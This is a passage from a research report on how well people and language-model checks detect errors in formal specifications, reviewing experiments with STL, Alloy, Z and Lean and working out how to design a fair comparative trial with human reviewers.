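If people approve a specification after imagining one good route, having to draw several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with a similar game in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent, and participants decided whether a specification guaranteed a win. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid", and the logical operators appeared as words such as "always" and "eventually".

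Each participant judged ten specifications under one of three conditions:

- The control group only gave answers.
- A second group had to draw routes first. Before answering "valid", a participant drew three routes that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", a participant drew one that satisfied it and lost.
- A third group did the same, but software rejected any route that broke the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

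| Condition | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time, and the differences in accuracy weren't significant. But the groups were small, with 13 people in the control group and 15 in the group with feedback after the researchers excluded eight who had given up on the task. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 16.

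The overall accuracy of 65% isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment, because participants chose between two answers here and among three before. Random guessing would give 50% with two answers and 33% with three, so participants beat chance by 15 percentage points here and by 12 before. The games, specifications and people were also different.

The drawing task may have helped so little because drawing three winning routes doesn't prove that a specification is valid. The specification may also allow a losing route, and one is enough to make it invalid. Someone who already believes a faulty specification can easily draw three winning routes and feel more certain. In line with this, on invalid specifications, the routes that accompanied wrong answers were more likely to satisfy the specification than those that accompanied right ones, so participants could understand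 what the formula allowed and still miss what was wrong with it.

Without feedback, people often misread the formula itself, and 34% of the routes they drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. With feedback, false alarms should have been nearly impossible, because no route that satisfies a valid specification can lose. Most of that group's remaining mistakes would then be missed errors or abandoned questions. Hurley and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for valid and invalid specifications in each condition, so readers can't check this or calculate detection rates.

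In the second STL experiment, validity had no significant effect on accuracy across all the groups. The affirmation bias therefore appeared clearly in the first experiment but not in the second. The third answer option may have contributed to the bias in the first experiment, or the second, with about a quarter as many judgements, may have been too small to detect it.

One participant had the good strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting people who do so for a living, such as lawyers and compliance officers. Neither idea has been tested in these experiments, but both would be easy to add to one with seeded errors.

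### What the Z studies add

Both STL experiments included many beginners, whereas earlier studies of Z, a specification notation that uses set theory and logic, involved people with training. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter and others found in the 1990s that computer scientists who knew Z often judged specifications by the shortcuts people use in everyday language. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and a short course helped people read the notation but did not help them interpret it correctly.

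One of these shortcuts is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the same terms as the rule. Take the correct enrolment formula from the university model:

```
all p : Person | some p.enrolled implies p in Student
```

Only someone who is not a student can break this rule, by enrolling. The formula mentions only enrolment and students, so a reader may think only of students and check whether they are enrolled. That reader would have trouble telling the formula from a wrong version that permits professors to enrol.

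Vinter's group also found that people reasoned less carefully when a specification referred to familiar things in the real world, as real requirements nearly always do. Replacing `Professor` and `Student` with neutral names such as `A` and `B` might therefore make reviewers more logical, but reviewers could no longer compare the formula with what someone wanted. An experimenter could use neutral names in one part of the test to find out whether mistakes come from trouble with the logic or from assumptions about universities.

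Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer obtained more encouraging results from students, who were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. As Siu and colleagues point out, the highest score is for recognizing symbols, which is mostly recall. Finding what is missing is closer to validation, so the 63% for incomplete operations may be a better guide to how well people validate specifications, though these students were taking a course on specification and verification at the time.

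### Pictures that hide the error

Reviewers can check a specification without reading its formulas. Alloy can generate situations that the specification allows and draw each one as a diagram, so reviewers can spot any that shouldn't be possible. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) calls a situation a "bad instance" if the formula allows it but the formula's author didn't mean it to. Looking for bad instances can expose a formula that is too weak. It is less suited to exposing one that is too strict, because Alloy never draws the situations that the formula wrongly forbids.

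Alloy's standard diagrams show everything as boxes and arrows, and they quickly become unreadable. One student told researchers that the diagrams were "essentially useless" with more than about ten objects. Many people therefore write their own drawing programs. Of the 58 student projects that Prasad and colleagues examined, 47 included some kind of custom picture.

Custom pictures can conceal the error that the reviewer is looking for. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in computer science, philosophers sit around a table and share forks, and there are as many forks as philosophers. If a specification doesn't limit the number of forks, Alloy may produce a situation with five philosophers and six forks. A custom drawing program written by an expert put five forks on the table and left out the sixth, so the picture looked right.

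Prasad and colleagues designed a small language that rearranges the standard diagram instead of replacing it. It can place the philosophers in a circle, for example, while keeping all six forks visible. If an instance can't fit the requested layout, the program shows an error message instead of a picture. They report that these diagrams were more effective than the standard ones in their experiments.

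The forks example shows that a visual aid designed with the correct specification in mind can hide errors. Before the reviewers start, the experimenter should display a bad instance for every seeded error and check that the error is visible. If it isn't, reviewers will miss it because of the drawing program, so their misses won't measure how well they review.

### Choosing reviewers and items

Measurements with formal specifications can guide some choices in an experiment on human reviewers. The other choices rest on experiments with requirements documents or on reasoning alone.

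| Factor | Measured with formal specifications | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with formal methods | A weak link with accuracy in Siu and colleagues, no significant link in Hurley and colleagues | How well specialists check specifications from their own field |
| Whether the item is valid | A large effect in the first STL experiment, no significant effect in the second | Whether people prefer to say yes or stop looking too soon |
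| Format | No significant effect on accuracy, although people preferred text | Whether format matters for long specifications |
| Drawing examples | Much more time, no significant gain in accuracy | Whether practice over several weeks would help |
| Reading procedures | A gain for documents mostly in tabular notation | Whether procedures would help with temporal logic or Alloy |
| Share of wrong items, warnings about planted errors, pay | Not varied in either STL experiment | Any effect at all |

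Reviewers' expertise affects how many faults they find in requirements documents. In experiments by Kantorowitz and colleagues, a team of final-year students found 36% to 39% of the planted faults, while a team of first-year students found 20% to 23%. It is best to recruit the kind of people who would check such specifications at work, because beginners' results are a poor guide to how well those people would do.

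People can misjudge how much they know about formal logic. In the first STL experiment, some participants counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic, and Siu and colleagues had to lower those participants' ratings. A short test before the experiment would be more reliable than asking people to rate themselves. The experimenter could ask which of several small situations a formula allows, and later use the answers to separate people who couldn't read the notation from people who could read it but missed the error.

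The share of wrong items is harder to choose. One in ten might be realistic, but a reviewer who sees 30 items would then judge only 3 wrong ones, compared with 15 if half the items were wrong. The experiment would need five times as many reviewers to collect the same number of judgements on wrong items. An even split is efficient, as long as the experimenter reports the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

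Reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare. Someone who has just approved twenty correct formulas may look less closely at the next one. Siu and colleagues note that their participants did not know how often specifications in the game were valid, whereas people who know a system usually have some expectation. To measure the effect of error frequency, the experimenter could give one group a set with 50% wrong items and another group a set with 10%, using the same wrong items in both as far as possible.

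Telling reviewers that somebody planted errors probably makes them more suspicious too. Schneider and colleagues told their teams to look for faults, and Kantorowitz and colleagues gave students a lecture on the types of faults they had planted. Their detection rates therefore describe reviewers who were expecting faults. A neutral instruction would be "Some of these specifications may be wrong", without a number or a list of error types. Comparing detection rates under this instruction and a more specific warning would show how much the specific warning affects them.

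People working on a real project should at least agree in advance that errors may be planted in its specification, although they would behave most naturally if nobody told them. The experimenter must also record every planted error and remove each one before anybody builds on the specification.

### Order, pay and time

A reviewer who has seen the correct formula for a requirement can recognize a wrong version just by noticing the change. Each person should therefore see only one version of each requirement. If every requirement has a reference, a harmless rewrite and two seeded errors, four groups of reviewers can cover all the versions:

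| Requirement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reference | rewrite | error 1 | error 2 |
| B | rewrite | error 1 | error 2 | reference |
| C | error 1 | error 2 | reference | rewrite |
| D | error 2 | reference | rewrite | error 1 |

Every group sees two correct and two wrong items, and every version gets reviewed. With more requirements, the pattern repeats. A program should shuffle the items separately for each reviewer, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same items. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of position over ten questions, but a session with 30 or more could be different. Reviewers shouldn't learn the right answers until the end, because earlier feedback would train them for the remaining items.

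An experimenter can compare two reading techniques by giving each to a separate group, which requires more people, or by following the order of the NASA experiment and adding the control group it lacked.

The way reviewers are paid affects how strict it makes sense for them to be. In the first STL experiment, participants received $5, plus $0.67 for each correct answer and a $25 prize for the best score. The average participant earned about $9 from the payments per answer, and somebody who always answered "valid" would have earned about $10. Participants lost no more pay for missing an error than for raising a false alarm, but in practice missing an error is usually worse.

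Suppose a reviewer thinks a specification is wrong with probability q, a missed error reduces the bonus by M, and a false alarm reduces it by A. Flagging is the better choice when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × A, which means

q > A ÷ (A + M)

If misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, reviewers do best to flag only when an error is more likely than not. If the penalty for a miss is four times as large, they do best to flag whenever the probability of an error exceeds 20%. The experimenter should choose penalties that roughly match the real harm from each kind of mistake and use the same ones for every technique. If penalties differ between techniques, one technique could appear to find more errors only because its users had more reason to flag.

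Reviewers seem to need less time than experimenters expect. Kantorowitz and colleagues gave some teams 20 minutes and others 40 to review the two-page costume-shop document, and both groups found about the same share of the faults. In the pilot study, the NASA developers had three hours per document, and only one took more than two. A formula may take longer to understand than a page of English, so experimenters should use a pilot test to set the time limit. Recording the time spent on each item also lets them identify reviewers who answered without reading.

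Working conditions can matter more than the technique. In the NASA pilot, people read 27-page documents at their own desks, with phone calls and other interruptions. For the main run, Basili and colleagues planned shorter documents, more practice and a classroom. They combined individual results to simulate teams of three. On the NASA documents, the share of defects these teams found with the usual technique rose from 30% in the pilot to 79% in the main run. Switching to the new technique in the main run added only 6 percentage points. The two runs had different participants and several things changed at once, so it isn't clear what caused the increase.

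### What to ask besides "valid" or "invalid"

Reviewers should rate their confidence after each answer, for example from 1 to 5. Together with the answer, this gives a ten-step scale from "certainly valid" to "certainly invalid". The experimenter can then move the cut-off for counting an answer as a flag, and compare people and model judges at the same false-alarm rate. But if confidence is as weakly related to correctness as it was in the first STL experiment, moving the cut-off won't separate correct specifications from wrong ones much better than random flagging would.

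A reviewer can also flag a wrong formula for a bad reason. For example, they might reject `all p : Professor | no p.enrolled` because they think professors should be allowed to take any course. The flag would count as a detection even though the reviewer misunderstood the requirement. To catch such cases, the experimenter can ask the reviewer for a concrete situation that the formula treats wrongly, such as a professor who is also a student and takes a course. The experimenter can then use a solver to check whether the formula forbids that situation, and the reference to determine whether it should.

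This extra question can slow reviewers down and frustrate them. When Hurley and colleagues had people draw routes, the time doubled and some participants became frustrated, particularly those who received no feedback. Having to produce an example situation may also change the review by making people more careful or discouraging them from flagging at all. The experimenter can avoid both effects by recording the verdict first and then asking for the situation on a random sample of flagged items.

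## Comparing validation techniques on the same errors

GPT-5's test cases caught about 94% of the students' wrong Alloy formulas, and back-translation caught 59% of the planted errors in DriftBench. The higher rate doesn't show that test cases are the better technique, because the two experiments used different requirements and errors and had different false-alarm rates. Ranking the techniques requires testing them on the same requirements and errors.

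### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment should test each technique on the same requirements and the same wrong versions of them. Otherwise one technique may score higher because its errors were easier to find.

A fair comparison also requires the techniques to have equal false-alarm rates. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) compared a combination of several checks on Lean statements with GPT-5.5 as a plain judge. The main score is the share of accepted statements that are wrong, and the combination had the lowest share on all three labelled collections. But it also flagged many more correct statements, which Mei and Douglas consider acceptable because other AI agents help sort out the false alarms.

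The table gives the detection rates implied by their counts, with false-alarm rates in brackets. The last column shows GPT-5.5's results with enough random flags added to its answers to match the combination's false-alarm rate. FLMF is Mei and Douglas's own collection, based on a reference work about mathematical functions, and Beyond Compilation contains graduate-level problems.

| Collection | Combined checks | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with random flags |
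|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 98% (45%) | 90% (18%) | 94% (45%) |
| Beyond Compilation | 97% (38%) | 91% (11%) | 93% (38%) |
| ProofNet | 93% (15%) | 87% (8%) | 88% (15%) |

At equal false-alarm rates, the combination still leads, but by about four or five percentage points instead of six to eight. The real lead may be smaller, because a judge with an adjustable cut-off would probably gain more than one that flags at random.

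When people take part, the comparison also has to give each technique the same amount of their time. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, drawing routes took about twice as long as simply answering. Route drawing should therefore be compared with having two people review each specification in the ordinary way, which would take about the same effort.

### Trials with people

A search of arXiv found no trial in which people used back-translation, scenarios and mutation on the same faulty specifications. The search didn't cover work published only in journals or conference proceedings, so such trials may exist.

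The closest comparison found for this report is the first STL experiment, in which Siu and colleagues showed people specifications as formulas, English text or decision trees. All three are ways of displaying a specification, and they leave people to work out its consequences themselves. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues mention two earlier user studies of temporal logic, but both compared notations. One compared LTL with two similar logics, and the other compared three specification languages.

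Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested back-translation as part of a conversation. A language model turns a requirement into an STL formula, and the system translates the formula back into English. The user either accepts the translation or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again. One requirement was that a projector blind must stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula used `F` instead of `G`, so the back-translation read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected that being closed at one instant was not enough, and the second formula was correct.

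On 500 requirements written by experts, this feedback raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to 98–99%. Most of the gain disappeared when the models were told only to try again, so the content of the feedback mattered more than the extra attempts. Ye and Yin also ran a 280-session user study, which they present as a test of whether people can rely on this process.

In their one comparison between techniques, back-translation agreed with experts' judgements in 99.5% of cases, while comparing the requirement directly with the formula agreed in at most 94.4%. Agreement depends on how many formulas are wrong, so these figures are not detection rates. If 11% were wrong, as in the strong models' first attempts, 99.5% agreement would mean a detection rate of at least 95%. Agreement of 94.4% would fit any detection rate from 49% to 100%, depending on how many of the disagreements were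 false alarms.

This result favours back-translation, and *Mathesis* probably does too, but the model judge did slightly better in Mohammad and Sheikh's DriftBench. Each experiment used different logics, models and errors, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking in all of them.

Some experiments apply two procedures to the same requirements without comparing them as techniques. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used both round-trip translation and seeded mutations on 64 safety requirements for hemodialysis machines. The mutations changed the requirements, and a solver tested whether each changed requirement still matched the original formal model. This measured how sensitive the formalization was to changes in wording, so the mutations weren't an alternative to round-trip translation.

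### Why such trials are hard to find

One obstacle to comparing these techniques is that they use different notations. Cunha and Macedo's tests are for Alloy, the DriftBench probes need Lean's prover, and the capture-the-flag experiments used STL. Two of the techniques would first have to be rebuilt in the notation of the third, and a poor result could then be caused by errors in the rebuilding.

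Techniques also need different inputs. A model judge needs only the requirement and the formula. Han and colleagues' shadows need a reference formalization that experts have already checked, and output mutants need correct outputs to start from. Some techniques can't run without a reference, but if the experimenter supplies one to every technique, the results won't apply to projects that don't have one.

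The techniques also differ in what counts as a detection. A judge gives a verdict, but back-translation produces a sentence that somebody has to compare with the requirement, and a scenario generator produces situations that somebody has to classify. Even rejecting a buggy program can be weaker evidence than it seems. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a specification is credited with rejecting a buggy program if it rejects a single wrong output, though it may accept many others.

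The main burden of trials with people is the work of running them, not the payments to participants. Siu and colleagues' payment scheme works out at roughly $900 for 62 people and 1,860 judgements, while Mei and Douglas spent about $550 on calls to language models. But Siu and colleagues also had to get approval from two research ethics bodies, recruit and train the participants, and write cases with indisputable answers. A researcher who improves a model judge can rerun it the same afternoon, but people who have already seen the cases can't take the test as if they were new, so each revision of a technique needs new people or new cases. This may help explain why none of the 25 papers in Siu and colleagues' survey tested its claims on outside readers.

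Researchers also tend to build test sets around their own methods. Of the 289 wrong items in FLMF, 100 come from the project's log of corrected errors, and Mei and Douglas's numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those. Other techniques are therefore tested on errors that were collected partly because these checks can find them. The correct items may also favor these checks, because most come from theorems that had already passed the project's semantic check.

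Cunha and Macedo point out that there is no shared benchmark. Mei and Douglas used four collections, each with its own definition of "correct". ProofNet's labels came from an audit of the statements. In Beyond Compilation, a statement counted as correct if GPT-5.2 had given it a score of at least 9. RLM25 has no labels, so Mei and Douglas treated all its statements as correct.

### When two techniques are better than one

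A team can use more than one technique, so it needs to know which errors each one misses as well as which technique finds the most. Suppose a set contains 50 formulas with swapped quantifiers and 50 with missing conditions. Two techniques each find 50 of the 100 errors. Their combined detection depends on which 50:

| Errors that technique A finds | Errors that technique B finds | Found by at least one |
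|---|---|---|
| 25 quantifiers, 25 conditions | 25 quantifiers, 25 conditions | 75 |
| 45 quantifiers, 5 conditions | 45 quantifiers, 5 conditions | 59 |
| 45 quantifiers, 5 conditions | 5 quantifiers, 45 conditions | 91 |

The last column assumes that the techniques find errors of each kind independently. In the first row, for example, each technique misses half the errors of either kind, so together they miss a quarter. If they found the same errors, using both would find only 50.

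For independent techniques with detection rates a and b,

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Applying the formula to the overall rates here gives 75%, which is correct only for the first row. It is 16 points too high for the second row and 16 points too low for the third.

Combining two techniques can also increase false alarms. If each technique flags 10% of correct formulas, the pair flags between 10% and 20% of them, or 19% if the false alarms are independent. The pair should therefore be compared with a single technique made strict enough to raise as many false alarms.

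### Errors that only one check can find

Mei and Douglas's method has three checks. The semantic check uses language models for back-translation and direct inspection. The numerical check computes both sides of a formula at sample values and tests whether the claimed relation holds. The vacuity check looks for theorems that are trivially true. For instance, it replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

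One theorem concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral in a quarter of the complex plane. The source lists these zeros in order of distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase along the list. No such list exists, because there are zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, so none can come first. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the proof went through. Every method in the comparison except the vacuity check accepted the statement, including the semantic check.

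In another case, the Lean statement was an accurate translation of a false theorem. It claims that for certain functions f there is a constant C such that

|1 − (the terms of f(z)/f(0) up to zᵐ)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|. No constant is large enough as z approaches 0. Only the numerical check flagged this one.

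Experts then examined the flags on statements that the collections had labelled correct. They sorted them into translation defects (the Lean statement doesn't match the text), source defects (the text itself is wrong or unclear) and false alarms:

| Collection | Check | Translation defects | Source defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | Semantic | 15 | 12 | 25 |
| | Numerical | 8 | 37 | 0 |
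| | Vacuity | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| | All three | 18 | 43 | 35 |
| RLM25 | Semantic | 184 | 21 | 143 |
| | Numerical | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| | Vacuity | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| | All three | 184 | 21 | 149 |

The rows don't quite match the number of flags. Some statements in Beyond Compilation seem to have both kinds of defect, and 19 of the semantic flags in RLM25 aren't accounted for.

In Beyond Compilation, the semantic check found 15 of the 18 known translation defects but only 12 of the 43 source defects, because a check that compares a formula with a text finds no mismatch when the formula repeats the text's mistake. The numerical check found 37 source defects, including 31 that the semantic check missed. Those 31 count as detections if the experiment measures whether the formula matches the author's intent, assuming the author meant to state a true theorem. If the experiment measures only whether the formula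 translates the text faithfully, the semantic check was right to pass them.

In RLM25, which comes from research projects, the mechanical checks found no defects that the semantic check had missed, and they added six false alarms. The numerical check flagged only 12 statements in RLM25, compared with 76 in Beyond Compilation. It works only on statements that a program can evaluate at sample points. Four of its 12 flags were false alarms caused by errors in linking Lean's definitions to the program's.

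None of these counts gives a detection rate, because the experts didn't look at statements that every check had passed.

Mei and Douglas also planted errors, which allows a direct test of the independence formula. Back-translation found 7 of 12 errors that dropped something stated in the source, and the numerical check found 10. If the two were independent, they should together find about 11, and the combined method did find 11. (According to the description, that method also includes direct inspection by GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 alone found all 12, so the combined figure seems to leave it out or to use a separate run.)

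Of 20 errors at points where a function is undefined, back-translation found 18 and the numerical check found 13. If the two techniques missed errors independently, they would find about 19 between them on average. They found 18, because the numerical check found neither of the two errors that back-translation missed. That could easily be chance, since a check that misses 35% of errors would miss both of two errors about 12% of the time.

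### Reviewers, proofs and probes

*AuXSpec* shows more clearly that two methods can find different errors. Of the 14 problems with known specification errors, review alone found 9, proof attempts alone found 2, and both found 3. In the 9 that only review found, which were mentioned earlier, both versions of the specification share a misunderstanding, so a proof that the versions agree can't reveal it.

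The proof attempts caught errors that are hard to see. In one case, the reviewer had passed a condition of the form "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B" because it appears to say that A and B are equivalent whenever i < n. Lean groups it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", so the specification rejected every output.

Earlier, the capture-recapture formula gave an upper limit of 24 faulty problems. With the actual split, it gives 12 × 5 ÷ 3 = 20, which would leave 6 that neither method found. This estimate relies on the doubtful assumption that the reviewer found the same proportion of the shared misunderstandings as of the errors found by proof attempts. The reviewer found 3 of those 5 errors, or 60%. At that rate, there would have been 15 shared misunderstandings, of which 6 remain. But 3 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate from 23% to 88%, which would put the number remaining anywhere from about 1 to 30. Shared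 misunderstandings may also be harder to spot than the errors that proofs reveal.

People can find errors that several automated checks miss, and those errors may be similar. Two experts reviewed 100 specifications written by the AuXSpec models that had passed both test cases and model judges. Ten were wrong, and in all ten the model had left out a restriction on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. Tests with random inputs had also missed these errors, because random inputs rarely come near such limits. Adding more random tests would therefore help less than adding one check aimed at input restrictions.

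*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) compares an automated technique with people who worked separately from it. The specifications are plain-language descriptions of old business software, recovered from the code. A probe is a question about the program's behaviour, such as what discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, paired with an answer taken from the code. A language model answers the question from the specification alone, and a second model call compares the two answers. If they disagree, the specification is probably wrong or incomplete.

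Professional analysts had audited the requirements of one industrial system without seeing the probes. The probes flagged 33 of the 43 requirements the analysts flagged (77%) and 374 of the 829 the analysts did not (45%). Flagging the same number of requirements at random would have hit about 20 of those 43, so the two methods tend to pick out the same requirements.

Erata and colleagues warn against calling the 45% a false-alarm rate, because the audit wasn't exhaustive and they had only excerpts of some documents. Some of the 374 could be real errors that the analysts missed. On another system, a panel of five specialists confirmed 15 of 24 findings from the probes, rejected 7 and split evenly on 2. The 77% has a similar problem as a detection rate, because it leaves out errors that the analysts overlooked. Planting errors before both the audit and the probes would have given each method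 a detection rate on the same known errors.

The probes also treat the code as correct, and their reference answers sometimes misstate what it does. In one case, a requirement correctly said that leaving an administration menu takes the user to the sign-on screen. The probe's reference answer was wrong, but the system changed the requirement to match it, and the specification's score went up.

### How many reviewers a trial needs

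Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people detect 75% of errors with one technique and 60% with another. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the experiment would find a difference of this size in 80% of repetitions, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p is their average, the number of judgements on wrong items needed for each technique is

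n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

which is about 152. Small differences need far more. To tell 60% from 65%, the experimenter would need 1,471.

The formula assumes independent judgements, but one reviewer's judgements are correlated, as are results for errors from the same requirement, so the same correction applies. With 20 wrong items per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the 152 judgements needed per technique increase by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 to 441, which requires 23 reviewers. Three techniques would need 69 reviewers.

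These numbers assume a separate group for each technique. In a crossed design, every reviewer uses every technique, on different requirements. A careful reviewer then raises the results of all the techniques, and much of the difference between people cancels out. Let k be the number of wrong items a reviewer judges with each technique, ρ the correlation between two results with the same technique, and τ the correlation between two results with different techniques. The multiplier becomes

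1 + (k − 1) × ρ − k × τ

If people who do well with one technique do equally well with the others, τ equals ρ and the multiplier is 1 − ρ, which is less than one. If skill with one technique is unrelated to skill with another, τ is zero and less cancels out.

Three techniques also make three pairs to compare, which gives chance three opportunities to produce a false result. A stricter threshold for each pair, 1.67% instead of 5%, raises the 152 to 203. The table gives the total number of reviewers for three techniques, with ρ = 0.1:

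| Design | One planned comparison | All three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 20 wrong items per reviewer | 69 | 90 |
| Crossed, 8 wrong items per technique, τ = 0 | 33 | 44 |
| Crossed, τ = 0.05 | 25 | 33 |
| Crossed, τ = 0.1 | 18 | 23 |

### A common trial

Forty-eight reviewers would be enough for every crossed row in the table. They could compare back-translation, scenarios and mutation on 48 Alloy requirements, which could come from Alloy4Fun's exercises. Each requirement needs four versions: the reference, a harmless rewrite, a seeded error and a natural error from a student's first attempt. The seeded errors should come from rules that the mutation technique doesn't use.

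Each reviewer judges one version of every requirement, 16 with each technique:

| Items per reviewer | Back-translation | Scenarios | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless rewrite | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Seeded error | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural error | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each requirement has 12 combinations of version and technique, and four reviewers judge each combination. Every technique therefore gets 384 judgements on wrong items, half of them on natural errors, and 384 on correct ones.

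Reviewers do not see the formula in any of the three techniques. With back-translation, the reviewer reads the requirement and an English version of the formula, and rates how well they match. With scenarios, the reviewer says whether the requirement allows each of several situations, which a language model wrote from the requirement alone. With mutation, the reviewer does the same for situations in which the formula and one of its mutants differ. A program then counts how often the reviewer's answers conflict with the formula. Adding a fourth technique, in which reviewers simply read the formula, would show whether any of the three is worth using, but it would require reviewers who know Alloy.

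Each item gets two minutes, about as long as people in the second STL experiment spent when they only had to answer. That makes 32 minutes per technique, plus training. A reviewer may not get through ten scenarios in that time, and the result should reflect this because a team would have the same problem.

The experimenter equalizes false-alarm rates by choosing a cut-off for each technique, such as a minimum rating or a maximum number of conflicts, that flags about 10% of correct items. The experimenter can set the cut-offs on half the requirements, compare the techniques on the other half, and then swap the halves. With 384 judgements, the margin of error on a 10% false-alarm rate is about four percentage points, so the rates will be only roughly equal.

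The same data can measure how much the errors missed with each technique overlap. For each wrong formula, the experimenter multiplies the share of reviewers who missed it with one technique by the share who missed it with the other. The average of these products estimates how often both would miss an error, and one minus that average is the combined detection rate. With only four reviewers per combination, the figure for a single formula is very rough, but the sampling errors tend to cancel across 96 wrong formulas. The estimate applies to two people who each use one technique, because one person using both might carry a misunderstanding from the first to the second.

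In a crossed design, using one technique can affect how a reviewer uses the next, a risk that separate groups avoid. For example, someone who has just classified a scenario about a professor who is also a student may look for such cases in the next back-translation. The experimenter should assign eight reviewers to each of the six possible orders and check whether results depend on which techniques came earlier. If they do, only the results from each reviewer's first technique are safe to compare. That leaves 16 reviewers and 128 judgements on wrong items per technique, too few to reliably tell a 60% detection rate from a 75% one.
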